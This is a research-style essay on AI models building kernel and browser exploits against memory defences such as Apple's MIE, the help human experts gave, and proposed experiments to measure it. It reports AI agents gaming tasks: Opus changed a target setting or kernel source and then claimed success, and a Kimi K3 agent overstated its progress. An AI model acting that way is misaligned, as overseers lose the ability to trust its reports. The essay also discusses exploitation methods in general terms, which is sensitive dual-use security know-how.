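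Apple has fixed the bugs, so this is no reason to doubt that they were real. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher formerly at Google, reviewed Calif's research but took no part in the testing. He found the technique notable because Apple had put so much effort into securing macOS. iClarified reports that he thought some of the excitement about Mythos Preview might be overblown, but that such tools could certainly help with serious vulnerability research. Neither Apple's fixes nor his review confirms who did which part of the work.

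In July, Calif said it would present the full exploit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and publish its complete technical report afterwards. The technical details can show how the exploit gets past the tag checks, but working out what the people added would also require a record of what they asked the model to do, what it suggested and which suggestions they rejected.

### An open challenge, and an attempt with Kimi K3

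When Calif disclosed the bugs, it challenged others to build their own exploit before the conference nine days later. Entrants had to use the two bugs to get from an ordinary account to full administrator rights on a modern Mac with all of MIE switched on. The challenge was open to "Humans, AI, and human-AI teams". Because entrants were given an explanation of the bugs, the challenge tested their ability to build the exploit, the part of the work where Calif thought people mattered most.

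On the same day, Dang publicly invited Matt Suiche, a security researcher, to enter his AI agent. Suiche published the agent's own account of its attempt in *Calif MIE, Part I* (2026). The agent ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Either the agent or Suiche chose this model, which doesn't refuse security work. According to that account, models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused to continue as soon as they saw a kernel crash log.

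The attempt took 43 active hours over about eight days and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agent triggered both bugs and built a primitive that could write a small value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory, which it confirmed in three ways. It also built a way to read a few bytes at a time from some kernel addresses, and it worked out how address randomisation had shifted the kernel on nine separate boots.

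The agent did not get administrator rights. It claims to have proved every primitive that counted towards the challenge, but in its own log it marked one of the two criteria as only partly met. Calif had also asked entrants to keep going after they could read and write kernel memory. The agent reports that it twice used its write primitive to turn off a security setting, and cites the system's instability afterwards as evidence. That is much weaker evidence than its checks on the primitive itself, because a bad write to kernel memory can make a system unstable for many reasons.

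Even so, the agent made real progress. The older Kimi K2.6 built no primitives on ExploitBench, though it had far fewer turns and nothing like Calif's detailed explanation of the bugs.

The agent got stuck because it could not find one piece of its own data in the kernel's memory. The data's address changes each time the machine starts. The leak could have provided clues to the address, but the memory it exposed was usually empty. The agent was working mainly in a virtual machine, a simulated Mac running on a real one, where little else was happening. According to the agent, a busy physical Mac would have left many more useful traces in memory.

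The agent spent two days on this problem and restarted the virtual machine dozens of times. According to its account, one weakness was that it kept looking for a reliable method and took a long time to accept that some steps might succeed only occasionally. It then built a program that restarted the machine and retried until an attempt succeeded.

It also describes the remaining work as "real but boring" and claims that none of it requires new insight. There is reason to doubt this. The agent had discovered that macOS keeps its records of users' permissions in memory that ordinary kernel code can't change. Apple also signs the pointers that an attacker would most like to replace. A data-only attack would therefore need another target, and the agent had only untested plans for reaching one.

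### What the attempt tested

The attempt is a weak test of MIE. Calif used a physical M5 Mac with the kernel's tag checks switched on. The agent worked in a virtual machine, and its list of active defences included address randomisation, pointer authentication and several others, but not memory tagging. It reported many kernel crashes and attributed none of them to a tag mismatch. The tag checks may not have been active, or the agent may never have reached a step where they mattered. Either way, the obstacle was address randomisation, which is much older than MIE and has many published bypasses.

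It wasn't a clean test of a model working alone either. The account describes Suiche as a reviewer who did not steer the technical choices, but he told the agent that repeating the same approach wouldn't help, that one idea was a dead end, and that it should look at the crash logs. Even brief advice like this can save days of work.

If the agent had succeeded with the tag checks on, that would have been strong evidence against Calif's view that people are needed. Its failure is much less informative, because Kimi K3 is a different model from Mythos Preview, worked in a less helpful environment, and ran out of time on an unrelated problem. A second attempt on a physical Mac might have got past that problem and shown whether the agent could deal with MIE.

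The agent wrote that a second part would compare its reasoning with Calif's solution. On 8 September, Suiche's website listed only the first part. The comparison could be more useful than the attempt itself, because it would show whether the agent had missed an idea or had the right one but could not make it work.

Stefan Esser, another researcher at Calif, has since described an AI agent playing a larger part in an attack on Apple's newest devices. Tsai (2026), in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, quotes Esser's summary of his forthcoming Black Hat talk on Exclaves, isolated parts of Apple's systems that help protect functions such as the light that shows when the camera is on. Esser writes that a single bug gave his team a foothold on older devices, and that an AI agent then kept finding more bugs until the team could run code on the newest ones. In the summary, he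 doesn't mention MIE or explain how much the team guided the agent.

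## Why a new defence may be harder for a model, and how to test it

Calif thinks Mythos Preview needed human help to get past MIE, but this doesn't explain the cause of the model's weakness. A new defence could be hard for a model because nobody has published a bypass to learn from, because failed attempts reveal too little, because success depends on luck, or because the defence removes an ability that the attack needs. Some of these obstacles would hinder a human expert just as much, so a model's failure against a new defence doesn't show that it is at a disadvantage compared with an expert.

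### No published bypass to learn from

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, attributes models' skill at exploitation to the countless puzzle solutions, research papers and conference talks they have seen. A new defence has no such literature. Its maker's documentation may describe what each check stops, but a published bypass would also show which step the defence leaves open, and a good one would mention the ideas that failed. Without a published bypass, a model has to find this out by experiment.

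The best reply is that a model can study the defence during the task. The QuickJS bug in Heelan's experiment had no public exploit, yet both of his agents worked out how to read and change the program's memory by studying its source code, debugging it and trying things out. Keeping the source code secret does not fully prevent this. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview reconstructing plausible source code from a compiled program, searching it for bugs and checking them against the original. They report finding exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, but gave no details because the bugs had not been fixed.

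Reading source code helps less with a defence built into a chip. For example, source code doesn't show the tiny delays that revealed the tags on Pixel phones, so an agent would have to suspect they existed and then measure them. Every defence that Heelan's agents faced also had known gaps, an advantage they wouldn't have against a new defence.

This explanation is easy to test by giving a model a written account of a bypass. If the model was failing mainly because it didn't know one, it should do much better. If it still fails, it has trouble carrying out the attack.

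### Little feedback after a crash

Memory tagging can waste a lot of an attacker's time by making it hard to tell an attack that nearly worked from one that had no chance. A program that stops at the first bad access may crash in much the same way whether the rest of the plan was good or useless. Wang and colleagues list poor feedback after a crash among the reasons the Linux kernel is so hard to exploit. The others are that unrelated programs keep rearranging the kernel's shared memory, many bugs depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and the kernel behaves differently across versions and configurations.

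However, agents can generate their own feedback. On the virtual phones that Shehada and Qian provided, agents could place probes inside the kernel to record what happened at a chosen point. A probe could show that a bug had corrupted data without causing a crash. For the stage where agents had to trigger each bug, the researchers also built the kernel with a tool that reports bad memory accesses.

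These instruments help an agent understand an attack, but the finished exploit has to work without them. Many of the Android attempts failed at this point. The instruments also have to observe the right defence. Kimi K3's virtual Mac gave no sign that its tag checks were running, so the agent may have been unable to learn from them.

Some benchmarks provide feedback that a real attacker would have to arrange. An agent in ExploitBench can submit its work any number of times, and after each submission the scoring program reports which capabilities the agent has demonstrated. Lee and Brumley kept these reports short, with no hints about what went wrong, but long before an agent can take control of the program, it still learns that its method of reading memory works. Running the same tasks with the reports hidden until the end would show how much they help.

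### Obstacles that depend on chance

Some defences leave an attack possible but make it unreliable. With Apple's four-bit tags, for example, a random guess is right one time in 16. This kind of obstacle should hinder a model less than a person, because repeating failed attempts is easy for an agent but tedious for a person.

Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues found agents getting past address randomisation by changing only part of an address and guessing the few bits they could not predict. Heelan gave each agent ten runs per task, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run on all but the hardest task. The run that solved the hardest task cost $50, but it was one of four in parallel, so the full cost was closer to $150.

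Heelan also explains that repetition stops helping when an agent has to search for an exploit inside somebody else's network, because a wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attack. An agent that searches offline can make its attempts on its own machine and use the result later. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction between offline and online exploitation but argues that attackers have the advantage in both. Even an exploit built offline may get only one chance, and Cheng and colleagues note that this makes reliability critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

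An agent can still improve that one chance by practising offline. If an exploit has ten steps that each work 90% of the time, the whole exploit works about 35% of the time. If the agent uses a few hundred test runs to raise each step to 99%, that rises to about 90%. Mozilla published a Firefox bug report in which a model made a race condition easier to win by giving the browser an unusually large amount of data to copy, which kept the timing window open longer.

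But practice won't improve the odds of guessing a properly random tag, so an agent has to find either a bug that reveals the tag or an attack that doesn't require guessing it.

### Tedious obstacles and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" to lose more value against models than hard barriers do. In their FreeBSD exploit, for example, the attack code was more than five times too long for the space available, so Mythos Preview split the attack into six requests. A human expert could have done the same, but might have spent much longer on the bookkeeping.

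Other writers have stated the argument more strongly. *The AIpocalypse* post claims that agents make tedious defences "useless". According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, such defences "crumble" while real barriers "still hold". Carlini and colleagues based their judgement on the exploits they had seen and did not measure how much value each kind of defence had lost. ExploitGym could be used to measure this, since its defences can be switched on one at a time, but its published results only compare runs with the standard defences off and on.

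Deciding which defences are hard barriers is also difficult. Carlini and colleagues give address randomisation and the rule that memory cannot be both writable and executable as examples of hard barriers. In an old mailing-list debate, Kees Cook, who works on hardening the Linux kernel, called address randomisation "a real (if statistical) defense" for remote services and tightly restricted containers. His examples help to explain why people disagree about randomisation. A remote attacker who can't see any of the machine's memory may have no way around it except a risky guess, but one with an account on the machine may find a second bug that reveals the address.

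One way to distinguish a tedious obstacle from a hard barrier is to ask whether the attacker can get past it with more of the same work, such as dividing an attack into smaller pieces, or needs a new ability, such as a way to read memory.

On this definition, hard barriers can also become less effective. An attacker usually needs a second bug to get past address randomisation. Finding one might have taken an expert weeks, but models have made bugs much easier to find. In one case, Mythos Preview found that the Linux kernel was giving ordinary programs one of its own addresses by design, so getting past randomisation didn't require a memory error.

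Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* argues that models can assemble exploit chains faster, so it is now more valuable to break the chain, even when the bug remains. It makes this case for the company's shadow stack and a companion check on where a program may jump. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, makes a similar case for CHERI, a processor design that stores the limits of each object with the pointer to it. Intel sells its protections, and Davis was writing for an alliance that promotes CHERI, so both have an interest in the conclusion.

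Still, a new defence may leave another route open. Intel acknowledges that researchers found corner cases in how Linux uses Intel's protections. They could keep an attack going from one memory fault to the next by exploiting how Linux handles a program's faults. GPT-5.2 also found a way around a shadow stack in Heelan's hardest task.

A single barrier can do little more than close one route. Mozilla's frozen prototypes blocked one way out of Firefox's sandboxes, but models found others, including one through a gap in the checks on data from a third-party library.

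Frozen prototypes would also stop a human expert from using that route. A barrier that works equally well against everyone makes attacks harder without putting models at a disadvantage to humans.

### The retained share

Designers learn from earlier defences, so a new defence may be stronger than older ones. If it is, a model will do worse against it even if the model was trained on everything published about exploitation. Researchers need a way to separate the effect of a defence's strength from the effect of its novelty.

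A useful starting point is the retained share, which is the number of successes with a defence on divided by the number with it off. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's retained share was 0.29. Using a ratio adjusts for some models being able to exploit more bugs than others when the defence is off.

In an invented example, a model attacks 40 bugs. It exploits 20 with no defence, 12 with an old defence and 4 with a new one. Its retained share is 12/20, or 0.6, against the old defence and 4/20, or 0.2, against the new one. The lower share looks like evidence that the model finds the new defence harder because it is new.

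But suppose that 16 of the 20 bugs it exploited were overflows into a neighbouring object and the other four were type confusions. Suppose also that the new defence is a tag check that stops all the overflows and none of the type confusions. The retained share would be 0.2 for any attacker who started with those 20 bugs. Publishing more articles about the defence would not change that share, because the mix of bugs accounts for the whole drop.

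The small sample adds more uncertainty. If the 20 bugs are a random sample, a retained share of 0.6 is consistent with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.78, and a share of 0.2 with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.42. The new defence is probably harder for this model, but 20 bugs are too few to tell how much harder. Researchers would need more bugs, or several attempts at each, to find out whether one attacker's drop is larger than another's.

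### Withholding a defence from training

A better experiment would compare attackers who differ in what they could have learned about the new defence. Each would try to exploit the same bugs with no defence, an old defence and the new one. One model would be trained before the first public bypass of the new defence and another after it. Human experts would attempt the same tasks before the bypass became public.

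The table shows one possible set of results. All the numbers are invented, and each attacker again starts with 40 bugs.

| Attacker | No defence | Old defence | New defence | Retained share, old | Retained share, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the bypass | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experts working before the bypass | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model trained after the bypass | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

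In this example, everyone does equally well against the old defence. The experts fall to 0.4 against the new one, so it is harder for people too. The earlier model falls further, to 0.2, which suggests it has an extra disadvantage. The later model shows no drop, which suggests learning about the bypass removed the difficulty. If the later model had also fallen to 0.2, the published bypass would have made no difference, and the defence would probably just be strong.

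Real results would be harder to interpret, because a later model is usually better in other ways too. In ExploitGym, the stronger models kept a larger share of their successes even against familiar defences. Results against the old defence help correct for this. If the later model's retained share rose from 0.6 to 0.75 against the old defence, some of its gain against the new one would probably come from general improvement. This correction is imperfect because general skill might help more against a harder defence.

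Researchers could also give the earlier model a description of the bypass during the task. This would be much quicker than waiting for a new model and would leave the model's other abilities unchanged. An AI company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training text includes the bypass. This would be the cleanest comparison, but it would be expensive for a large model.

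### Making the comparison fair

It is hard to find a defence that is entirely new to a model. Arm published its specification for memory tagging six years before Apple announced MIE, so a model could have learned about the central idea before Apple's version existed. To test a model on an unfamiliar defence, researchers could borrow a prototype from its designer before it is announced, or build a defence for the experiment and add it to an open-source program.

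The defence would need a weakness that its designers had confirmed and kept secret. Otherwise, a model might fail because no bypass exists. ExploitGym has a version of this problem, because Wang and colleagues do not have working exploits for some of its tasks.

The bugs are a separate problem, because if exploits for them became public between the two rounds, the later model might remember those as well as the bypass. But researchers can't responsibly keep a serious zero-day secret for a year while they wait for the next model. They could instead plant bugs of known classes in a private copy of a program, or use old bugs that have fixes but no public exploits. Planted bugs would be less realistic but would give the researchers much more control.

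An equal budget for each attacker can mean equal money, time or effort, and the choice affects the result. Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns because a cost limit disadvantages models with expensive providers and a time limit disadvantages models with slow ones. They report that the number of turns agents took in ExploitGym's two hours varied about eightfold between models. Human experts don't work in turns, so comparing them with models would require measuring working hours or money. Plotting success against budget would be more informative than picking one limit, since an expert could easily do better at one budget and a model at another.

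A model also has to make a serious attempt. Researchers use the term "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they concluded that a bug could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The score counts these early stops and refusals as failures, although the models may have been able to go further.

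A new defence could make models stop early more often. Its documentation will probably describe it as strong, and nothing in a model's training will contradict this, so the model might give up when it could have found a bypass. To reduce this problem, researchers could use models without safety refusals, send standard messages telling them to continue, and try more than one harness. They would also need to treat every model alike. In ExploitGym, for example, only Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

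The experts' prior knowledge can also affect the comparison. An expert who had helped design the defence would know far more than the public documents contain, while one who had never worked on that kind of system might do worse than the model for reasons unrelated to the defence. The experts' results would be easier to interpret if the researchers recorded what each expert already knew and gave everybody the same documentation.

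### Experiments that come close

Heelan's experiment has several of these features, including a bug with no public exploit, varied defences and token limits. He also required some exploits to work when the starting layout of the program's memory was unknown. But the experiment covered only one bug and had no human comparison group or new defence.

ExploitGym has the opposite strengths. It contains 898 bugs, and researchers can switch its defences on and off. They could use part of it for the proposed experiment by adding an unpublished defence to one of its open-source programs. They would also have to test every bug with the defence on, rather than only those a model had already exploited.

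Testing models on unfamiliar systems could also help to separate the effect of a defence's novelty from that of its strength. Heelan suggests using the software inside routers and internet-connected cameras. In January he predicted, almost with certainty, that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for many of these devices with less than a week of work. If researchers chose devices with weak defences but little public documentation, a model's failures would be better evidence that unfamiliarity itself makes the task harder. The Android study is only a partial example because it combined an unusual environment with strong defences.

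David Lie and Bruce Schneier raise a related worry, reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, that Mythos Preview may succeed in unfamiliar domains when someone else supplies the expertise that AI companies lack. To test this, the experiment would need another group, made up of experts working with the earlier model. If this group's retained share against the new defence were higher than that of either the model alone or the experts alone, each would be contributing something the other lacked.

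## What human experts did in documented cases

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence of what experts add comes from people's accounts of working with a model, some of which include their prompts. None of the cases below involved a new defence, so they show how people help a model build exploits in general rather than how Calif got past MIE.

Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026), one of the fullest records, lists the 44 prompts that a researcher typed while Claude turned a public security notice into an exploit that takes over a FreeBSD machine across a network. The bug appears to be the one that Carlini and colleagues described, in which the buffer had no stack canary. FreeBSD also kept its kernel at fixed addresses. The job took about eight hours. Claude worked for about four of them, and the researcher was away for much of the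 time.

Few of the prompts contain expertise about exploits. About a quarter deal with the write-up, tidying the finished exploit or the list of prompts itself. In several others, the experts told the model to continue or repeated that the goal was full control of the machine. In the most technical prompts, they rejected approaches that a remote attacker couldn't use and, in one case, pointed the model to an earlier exploit with a similar final step.

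### Choosing where to look

Adam Crosser of the security company Praetorian used Claude Opus 4.6 to search FreeBSD's kernel. In Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* (2026), he explains that a conference talk gave him an idea of where to look. Programmers wrote much of FreeBSD's code in the 1990s, assuming that only the machine's administrator would call it. FreeBSD later added jails, which are isolated environments with their own administrators, who can reach some of the old code. Crosser pointed the model at the parts of the kernel that jails expose. The whole project found about eight vulnerabilities, some of which he used to escape from a jail.

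Crosser contributed technical knowledge here, although he got it from a public talk. An expert can also supply such knowledge in a few words of a prompt. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes an audit that began with a single prompt, covered more than 35 source files and produced 39 confirmed findings. Three of them became exploits that take over a machine remotely. The prompt named several network protocols and asked the model to follow their data into "any storage target", and all three exploits attack FreeBSD's storage-target code. The model might have looked there without the researcher's instruction.

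People used to narrow the search much further. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of Linux code that he had selected, and telling it what the code did, who might attack it and which class of bug to look for. Newer models can search more widely, but Crosser still got better results by asking for one class of bug than by asking for any security problem.

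In Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026), three researchers describe attacking Chrome with a chain of five bugs. They call their choice of what to show the models "the decisive factor" in finding the bugs. Quang Luong, who found all five, had almost no background in browser research. This complicates the team's view that the AI needed "experienced hands", though he may have been good at working with models or at security research generally.

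### Choosing which bug to exploit

*I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company Hacktron asked Opus 4.6 to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat app Discord. The model first chose its own targets from a list of bugs that Google had since fixed, and 27 approaches failed over 22 sessions. The researcher eventually took over the choice and picked a bug that the model had already explored without realising it was the easier one. After another day, the model could read and write memory inside the V8 sandbox. The researcher then selected a published sandbox bypass, and the model had a complete exploit after four days.

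The researcher calls this role "purely operational", because it involved stopping hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets without explaining how V8 works. That description understates the expertise needed to recognise which bug was workable and which published bypass would fit. The researcher also knew how to exploit one of the bugs that the model had failed to exploit.

### Test machines and plans

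Crosser gave the model a virtual machine with a memory checker so it could test its guesses about bugs. The model first tried to write the whole exploit at once, but the result was broken in several places and it was unclear which fault to fix first. Crosser then introduced a plan with five levels, each adding one new difficulty, which the second part of Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* describes. The model had to trigger the bug, then control what the processor executed next, and so on. With this plan, they had two working jail escapes after a weekend.

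Dividing an exploit into smaller tasks takes security expertise, not just project management skill. But the same plan would suit many memory-corruption bugs, so an expert could write it once and put it in the harness.

Crosser had connected a kernel debugger for the model to use, but the model got its information from crash reports instead, which also worked.

Some projects need few prompts because people did a lot of work beforehand. Origin (2026) describes a researcher who built software to compare Windows updates, a virtual machine with a kernel debugger, and tools that let an agent control both. After some debugging of this setup, the agent produced a Windows exploit "without much guidance". Counting only the researcher's messages during that run would miss most of the human contribution.

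### Supplying an idea

The clearest case of useful technical advice comes from the Chrome chain. The team had a working attack on V8's test program and left Claude to adapt it to the full browser. The attack relied on a built-in function that was no longer available. Claude tried many strategies but did not come up with the idea of faking a particular internal object. The researchers gave it a four-word hint that named the object, and Calif says Claude "figured it out immediately". Claude evidently could carry out the idea once someone suggested it.

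Crosser gave a similar hint after the model had cheated. The model couldn't find a piece of kernel code that one exploit needed, so it wrote a kernel module containing that code and tried to load it, which an attacker inside a jail couldn't do. Crosser told it to look instead at the table of functions that the kernel uses for open files, and this led to a working attack.

Experts can also advise a model by telling it what to read. In Calif's *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit*, a researcher gave Claude an article from the hacker magazine *Phrack* about attacking rsync, a program for copying files between computers. Claude began inventing a complicated method of its own. The researcher asked whether it was following the article, then told it to read the article properly. In its notes on the session, Claude called the researcher's question a "critical redirect" because the published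 method was simpler and more reliable. The researcher also told Claude to use a debugger, which it relied on for the rest of the work.

That session took 12 prompts. A second researcher then gave Claude the write-up and the exploit, with one file missing, and asked it to reproduce the attack on a machine with a different kind of processor. Claude rebuilt the missing file and had a working exploit after about 90 minutes. It could use the written lessons from the first session without the person who had taught them, and needed only the second researcher's instruction and one permission to continue.

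Models supplied ideas too. The Chrome team could read the browser's memory only as pixel colours and didn't know how to recover the exact bytes. Claude pointed them to a mathematical result about when a computer can subtract two numbers without rounding, which solved the problem.

Suiche tested his agent, Twinkle, on an exploit he published in 2020 for Windows on Arm processors. He told it that the technique was less general than the version for other processors. *SMBaloo, Part II* (Twinkle, 2026) identifies the weak step as a guess about where one object sits in memory and proposes checking a short list of likely places. The agent also studied a current version of Windows and found that one of its earlier explanations was wrong, but it never ran the proposed method on a real device. It describes its work as "continuation, not origination", which seems fair, because Suiche supplied the exploit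 and told it there was a weakness to find.

### Dead ends, including the human's

Models often needed somebody to tell them to stop pursuing ideas that weren't working. Hacktron's researcher found that in long sessions, Opus forgot what it had tried and returned to ideas that had already failed. Crosser had the same problem when the software shortened the conversation to save space, and often cleared the conversation and started again. Noticing that a model is stuck may require knowledge of exploits, though restarting it does not. A harness can do some of this work. ExploitBench's harness, for example, automatically coached models when they were running low on turns.

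Sometimes the human pointed the model in the wrong direction. *How I Get Root on FreeBSD with a Shell Script* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another FreeBSD exploit from the model's point of view. The model had found a bug that let an ordinary user corrupt data belonging to another program. The human suggested two kinds of program to attack. One would have required a second bug, and the other depended on a feature that FreeBSD leaves off by default. They spent time on the second before giving up on it.

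The human then told the model to shut everything down and start fresh. The model listed the privileged programs that run on a standard FreeBSD machine and noticed one that any user could cause to start, which became the target of the successful attack. The human's instruction contained no technical idea, but it ended the search that their earlier suggestions had prolonged. The exploit still took two days and 21 versions, partly because the model's testing tool kept erasing data that the attack needed.

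In Calif's *Discovering a 0-Day in Zero Day* (2026), a researcher on his first day at the firm used Opus 4.6 to attack radare2, a tool for analysing programs. He first asked about memory corruption and other complex bugs. The model claimed to have found several serious ones but couldn't trigger any of them. He then told it to concentrate on command injection, in which a program mistakes an attacker's data for a command, and it found a real vulnerability 66 minutes after he had installed the software. radare2 may have contained real memory bugs too, since a reader commented that he had found two in 20 minutes with a simple text search.

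Human misunderstandings caused smaller delays. In the 44-prompt session, the researcher first wanted to run the test in a container. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a container on another operating system couldn't have tested a FreeBSD kernel bug. Settling on a virtual machine took three more prompts.

### Checking the result

Models sometimes break the conditions set for an attack. Opus changed a setting in Hacktron's target so that a web page could start other programs, then presented the result as a success. In Praetorian's work, it changed the kernel's source code to make a bug appear. A program can catch this kind of cheating by running the exploit on a clean machine, as Shehada and Qian did.

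Another of Praetorian's cases needed a person to judge whether the exploit mattered. The model found a real bug in the code that reads disks and wrote an attack that gained full control of the machine. But the attack required the victim to load a disk prepared by the attacker, with a safety setting switched off. Praetorian points out that anyone who can arrange that can take over the machine without the bug. The exploit would have passed an automatic check for administrator rights. To see the problem, Crosser had to know what loading such a disk with the setting off would already allow.

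Fixing bugs calls for similar judgement. Claude's first patch for radare2 stopped the attack but also damaged the names of ordinary functions. The researcher asked what the affected command was for, and Claude proposed a better patch. A maintainer then pointed out a simpler fix, a single character that kept radare2 from interpreting the text as a command.

### Reporting the bug

Calif's three exploits against FreeBSD's storage code all use a connection between two machines that trust each other completely. The maintainers decided that a proper fix would require a new protocol, so they added a warning to the manual and allowed Calif to publish. Reaching this outcome took negotiation and knowledge of how people use FreeBSD, neither of which helps a model build an exploit.

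Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* recommends including a suggested patch with each report and talking to maintainers by video early. After its first meeting with the FreeBSD team, Calif set up a direct channel, and many of its later reports led to fixes within days. The firm took its MIE report to Apple in person, partly so it wouldn't get lost among other submissions.

### The cases compared

The table treats the original rsync attack and its port as separate cases. "Established" means that the defences were already in wide use.

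| Case | Defences | Human time | Interventions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, over the network | Weak | Not reported; about 8 hours elapsed | 44 prompts: goals, questions, corrections and write-up requests | Full control |
| FreeBSD, local user | Not reported | Not reported; two days elapsed | Total not stated; two failed ideas and an order to restart | Administrator rights |
| FreeBSD storage code | Weak | Not reported | One prompt for the audit; total for the exploits not stated | Three remote exploits |
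| FreeBSD jails | Established | Not reported; a weekend elapsed for the exploits | Total not reported; a plan, restarts and a technical idea | Two jail escapes |
| Chrome, five bugs | Established | Not reported; three people part-time for three months | Total not reported; choice of material, checking and a technical hint | Working chain |
| Chrome inside Discord | Established, with a public sandbox bypass | About 20 hours | Total not reported; choice of both bugs, and restarts | Working exploit |
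| rsync, original | Established, with a published method | Not reported | 12 prompts: corrections and a pointer to the article | Working exploit |
| rsync, port | Same, with a working example | Not reported; about 90 minutes elapsed | One instruction and one permission | Working exploit |
| radare2 | Memory defences irrelevant | Not reported; under 7 hours elapsed | 13 prompts: changes of direction and a rejected patch | Working attack and a fix |
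| Windows on Arm | Established | Not reported | Total not reported; an old exploit and a question | Untested proposal |

Only Hacktron reports how many hours a person spent. It can also be unclear which defences were present. Praetorian says its jail escapes had to defeat address randomisation, while Calif says FreeBSD's standard kernel ships without it.

### Why these accounts can mislead

People mostly publish their successes. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), which introduces the series that many of these cases come from, promises "the most interesting security bugs and exploits". A series selected for interest can't show how often experts working with models fail. Suiche's account of the Kimi K3 attempt is a useful exception, because that attempt ended without administrator rights. Hacktron's 27 failed approaches also help, but readers know about them only because the project eventually succeeded.

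The participants also decide who gets the credit. Calif writes that Claude "wrote everything itself" in the 44-prompt session, which is true of the code but leaves out the corrections. A commenter in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* points out that the session only produced an exploit for a bug that was already public, so it shouldn't be credited with finding the bug. In the story told from the model's point of view, the model does the kernel reading and the arithmetic, and the human keeps the goal clear. Nobody independent checked that division of work. Praetorian and Hacktron also sell security services, so they have the same interest as Calif in how the credit is shared.

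A log of prompts is better evidence than a recollection, but these logs have flaws. In Calif's 44-prompt session, the researcher got the list of prompts by asking the model for it at the end. Two entries, 12 places apart, are identical, including a typing error. The researcher may have pasted the message twice, or the model may have repeated it by mistake. The list also omits the model's replies, so readers can't see what each message corrected or what happened next. The first rsync write-up left out some prompts until the researcher complained.

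Claims about time saved are experts' guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. Crosser thinks his weekend's work could have taken one or two weeks without a model. The Chrome team estimates that a leading firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work.

It is just as hard to know what the model would have done without the person. Neither the researcher nor Opus could exploit one of the V8 bugs on Hacktron's list. Exploit Intel claims that its automated pipeline exploited the same bug in 75 minutes for $14.38, but it built the pipeline and may be counting something less than a full exploit chain as success. If the claim is right, a better harness or model could have replaced the missing expertise. Many of the other cases used Opus 4.6, and newer models may need less of the planning and restarting that it required.

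Researchers could test a piece of advice by copying a session just before the human steps in. Some copies would receive the advice and others only a message to continue, all with the same budget. If the Chrome team had done this before giving its four-word hint, it would know whether Claude needed the idea or just more time.

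## People alone, models alone and teams compared

Copying a session could show whether a single hint mattered. To find out what people add over a whole task, researchers have to compare people working alone, a model working alone, and people working with the model.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let H, A and T be the success rates of the humans, the AI and the team on the same tasks. Two differences between them matter:

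- Augmentation = T − H
- Synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the higher of the two rates

Augmentation is how much better the team does than people alone, and synergy is how much better it does than the people or the model alone, whichever does better. If experts alone exploited 50% of a set of bugs, a model alone exploited 60%, and the team exploited 65%, augmentation would be 65 − 50 = 15 points and synergy would be 65 − 60 = 5 points. Calif's account of the Mac exploit implies positive synergy, because the firm credits the model with real help but says it could not have succeeded alone.

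Many studies never test the model alone. Suppose researchers know only that people alone succeed 50% of the time and teams 65%. The table shows three possibilities that fit these results equally well.

| Model alone (unmeasured) | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 60% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 15 points | −15 points |

In the last row, the team did worse than the model alone. The researchers can conclude only that synergy is at most 15 points, because max(H, A) can't be lower than H.

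Synergy also depends on whether people and models fail at different tasks. If the model can exploit every bug the experts can, a team that keeps whichever attempt works will reach 60%, and synergy will be zero. If their successes are unrelated, the same team will reach 80%, because both fail on only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the bugs. A team can do better than this when one partner supplies a step the other lacks, as the researchers did with their hint in Calif's Chrome attack, or worse when people steer the model away from a good idea.

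### Results from other fields

Both terms come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from many kinds of work. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

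Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't be used to measure synergy.

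People gained most from AI on tasks where the AI alone was stronger than they were. Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Calif describes a similar division in its own work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the higher synergy. Results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

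Small experiments tend to make synergy look slightly worse than it is. The team has to beat whichever of the other two groups scored higher, and when those groups have similar true success rates, the higher score is usually partly due to luck.

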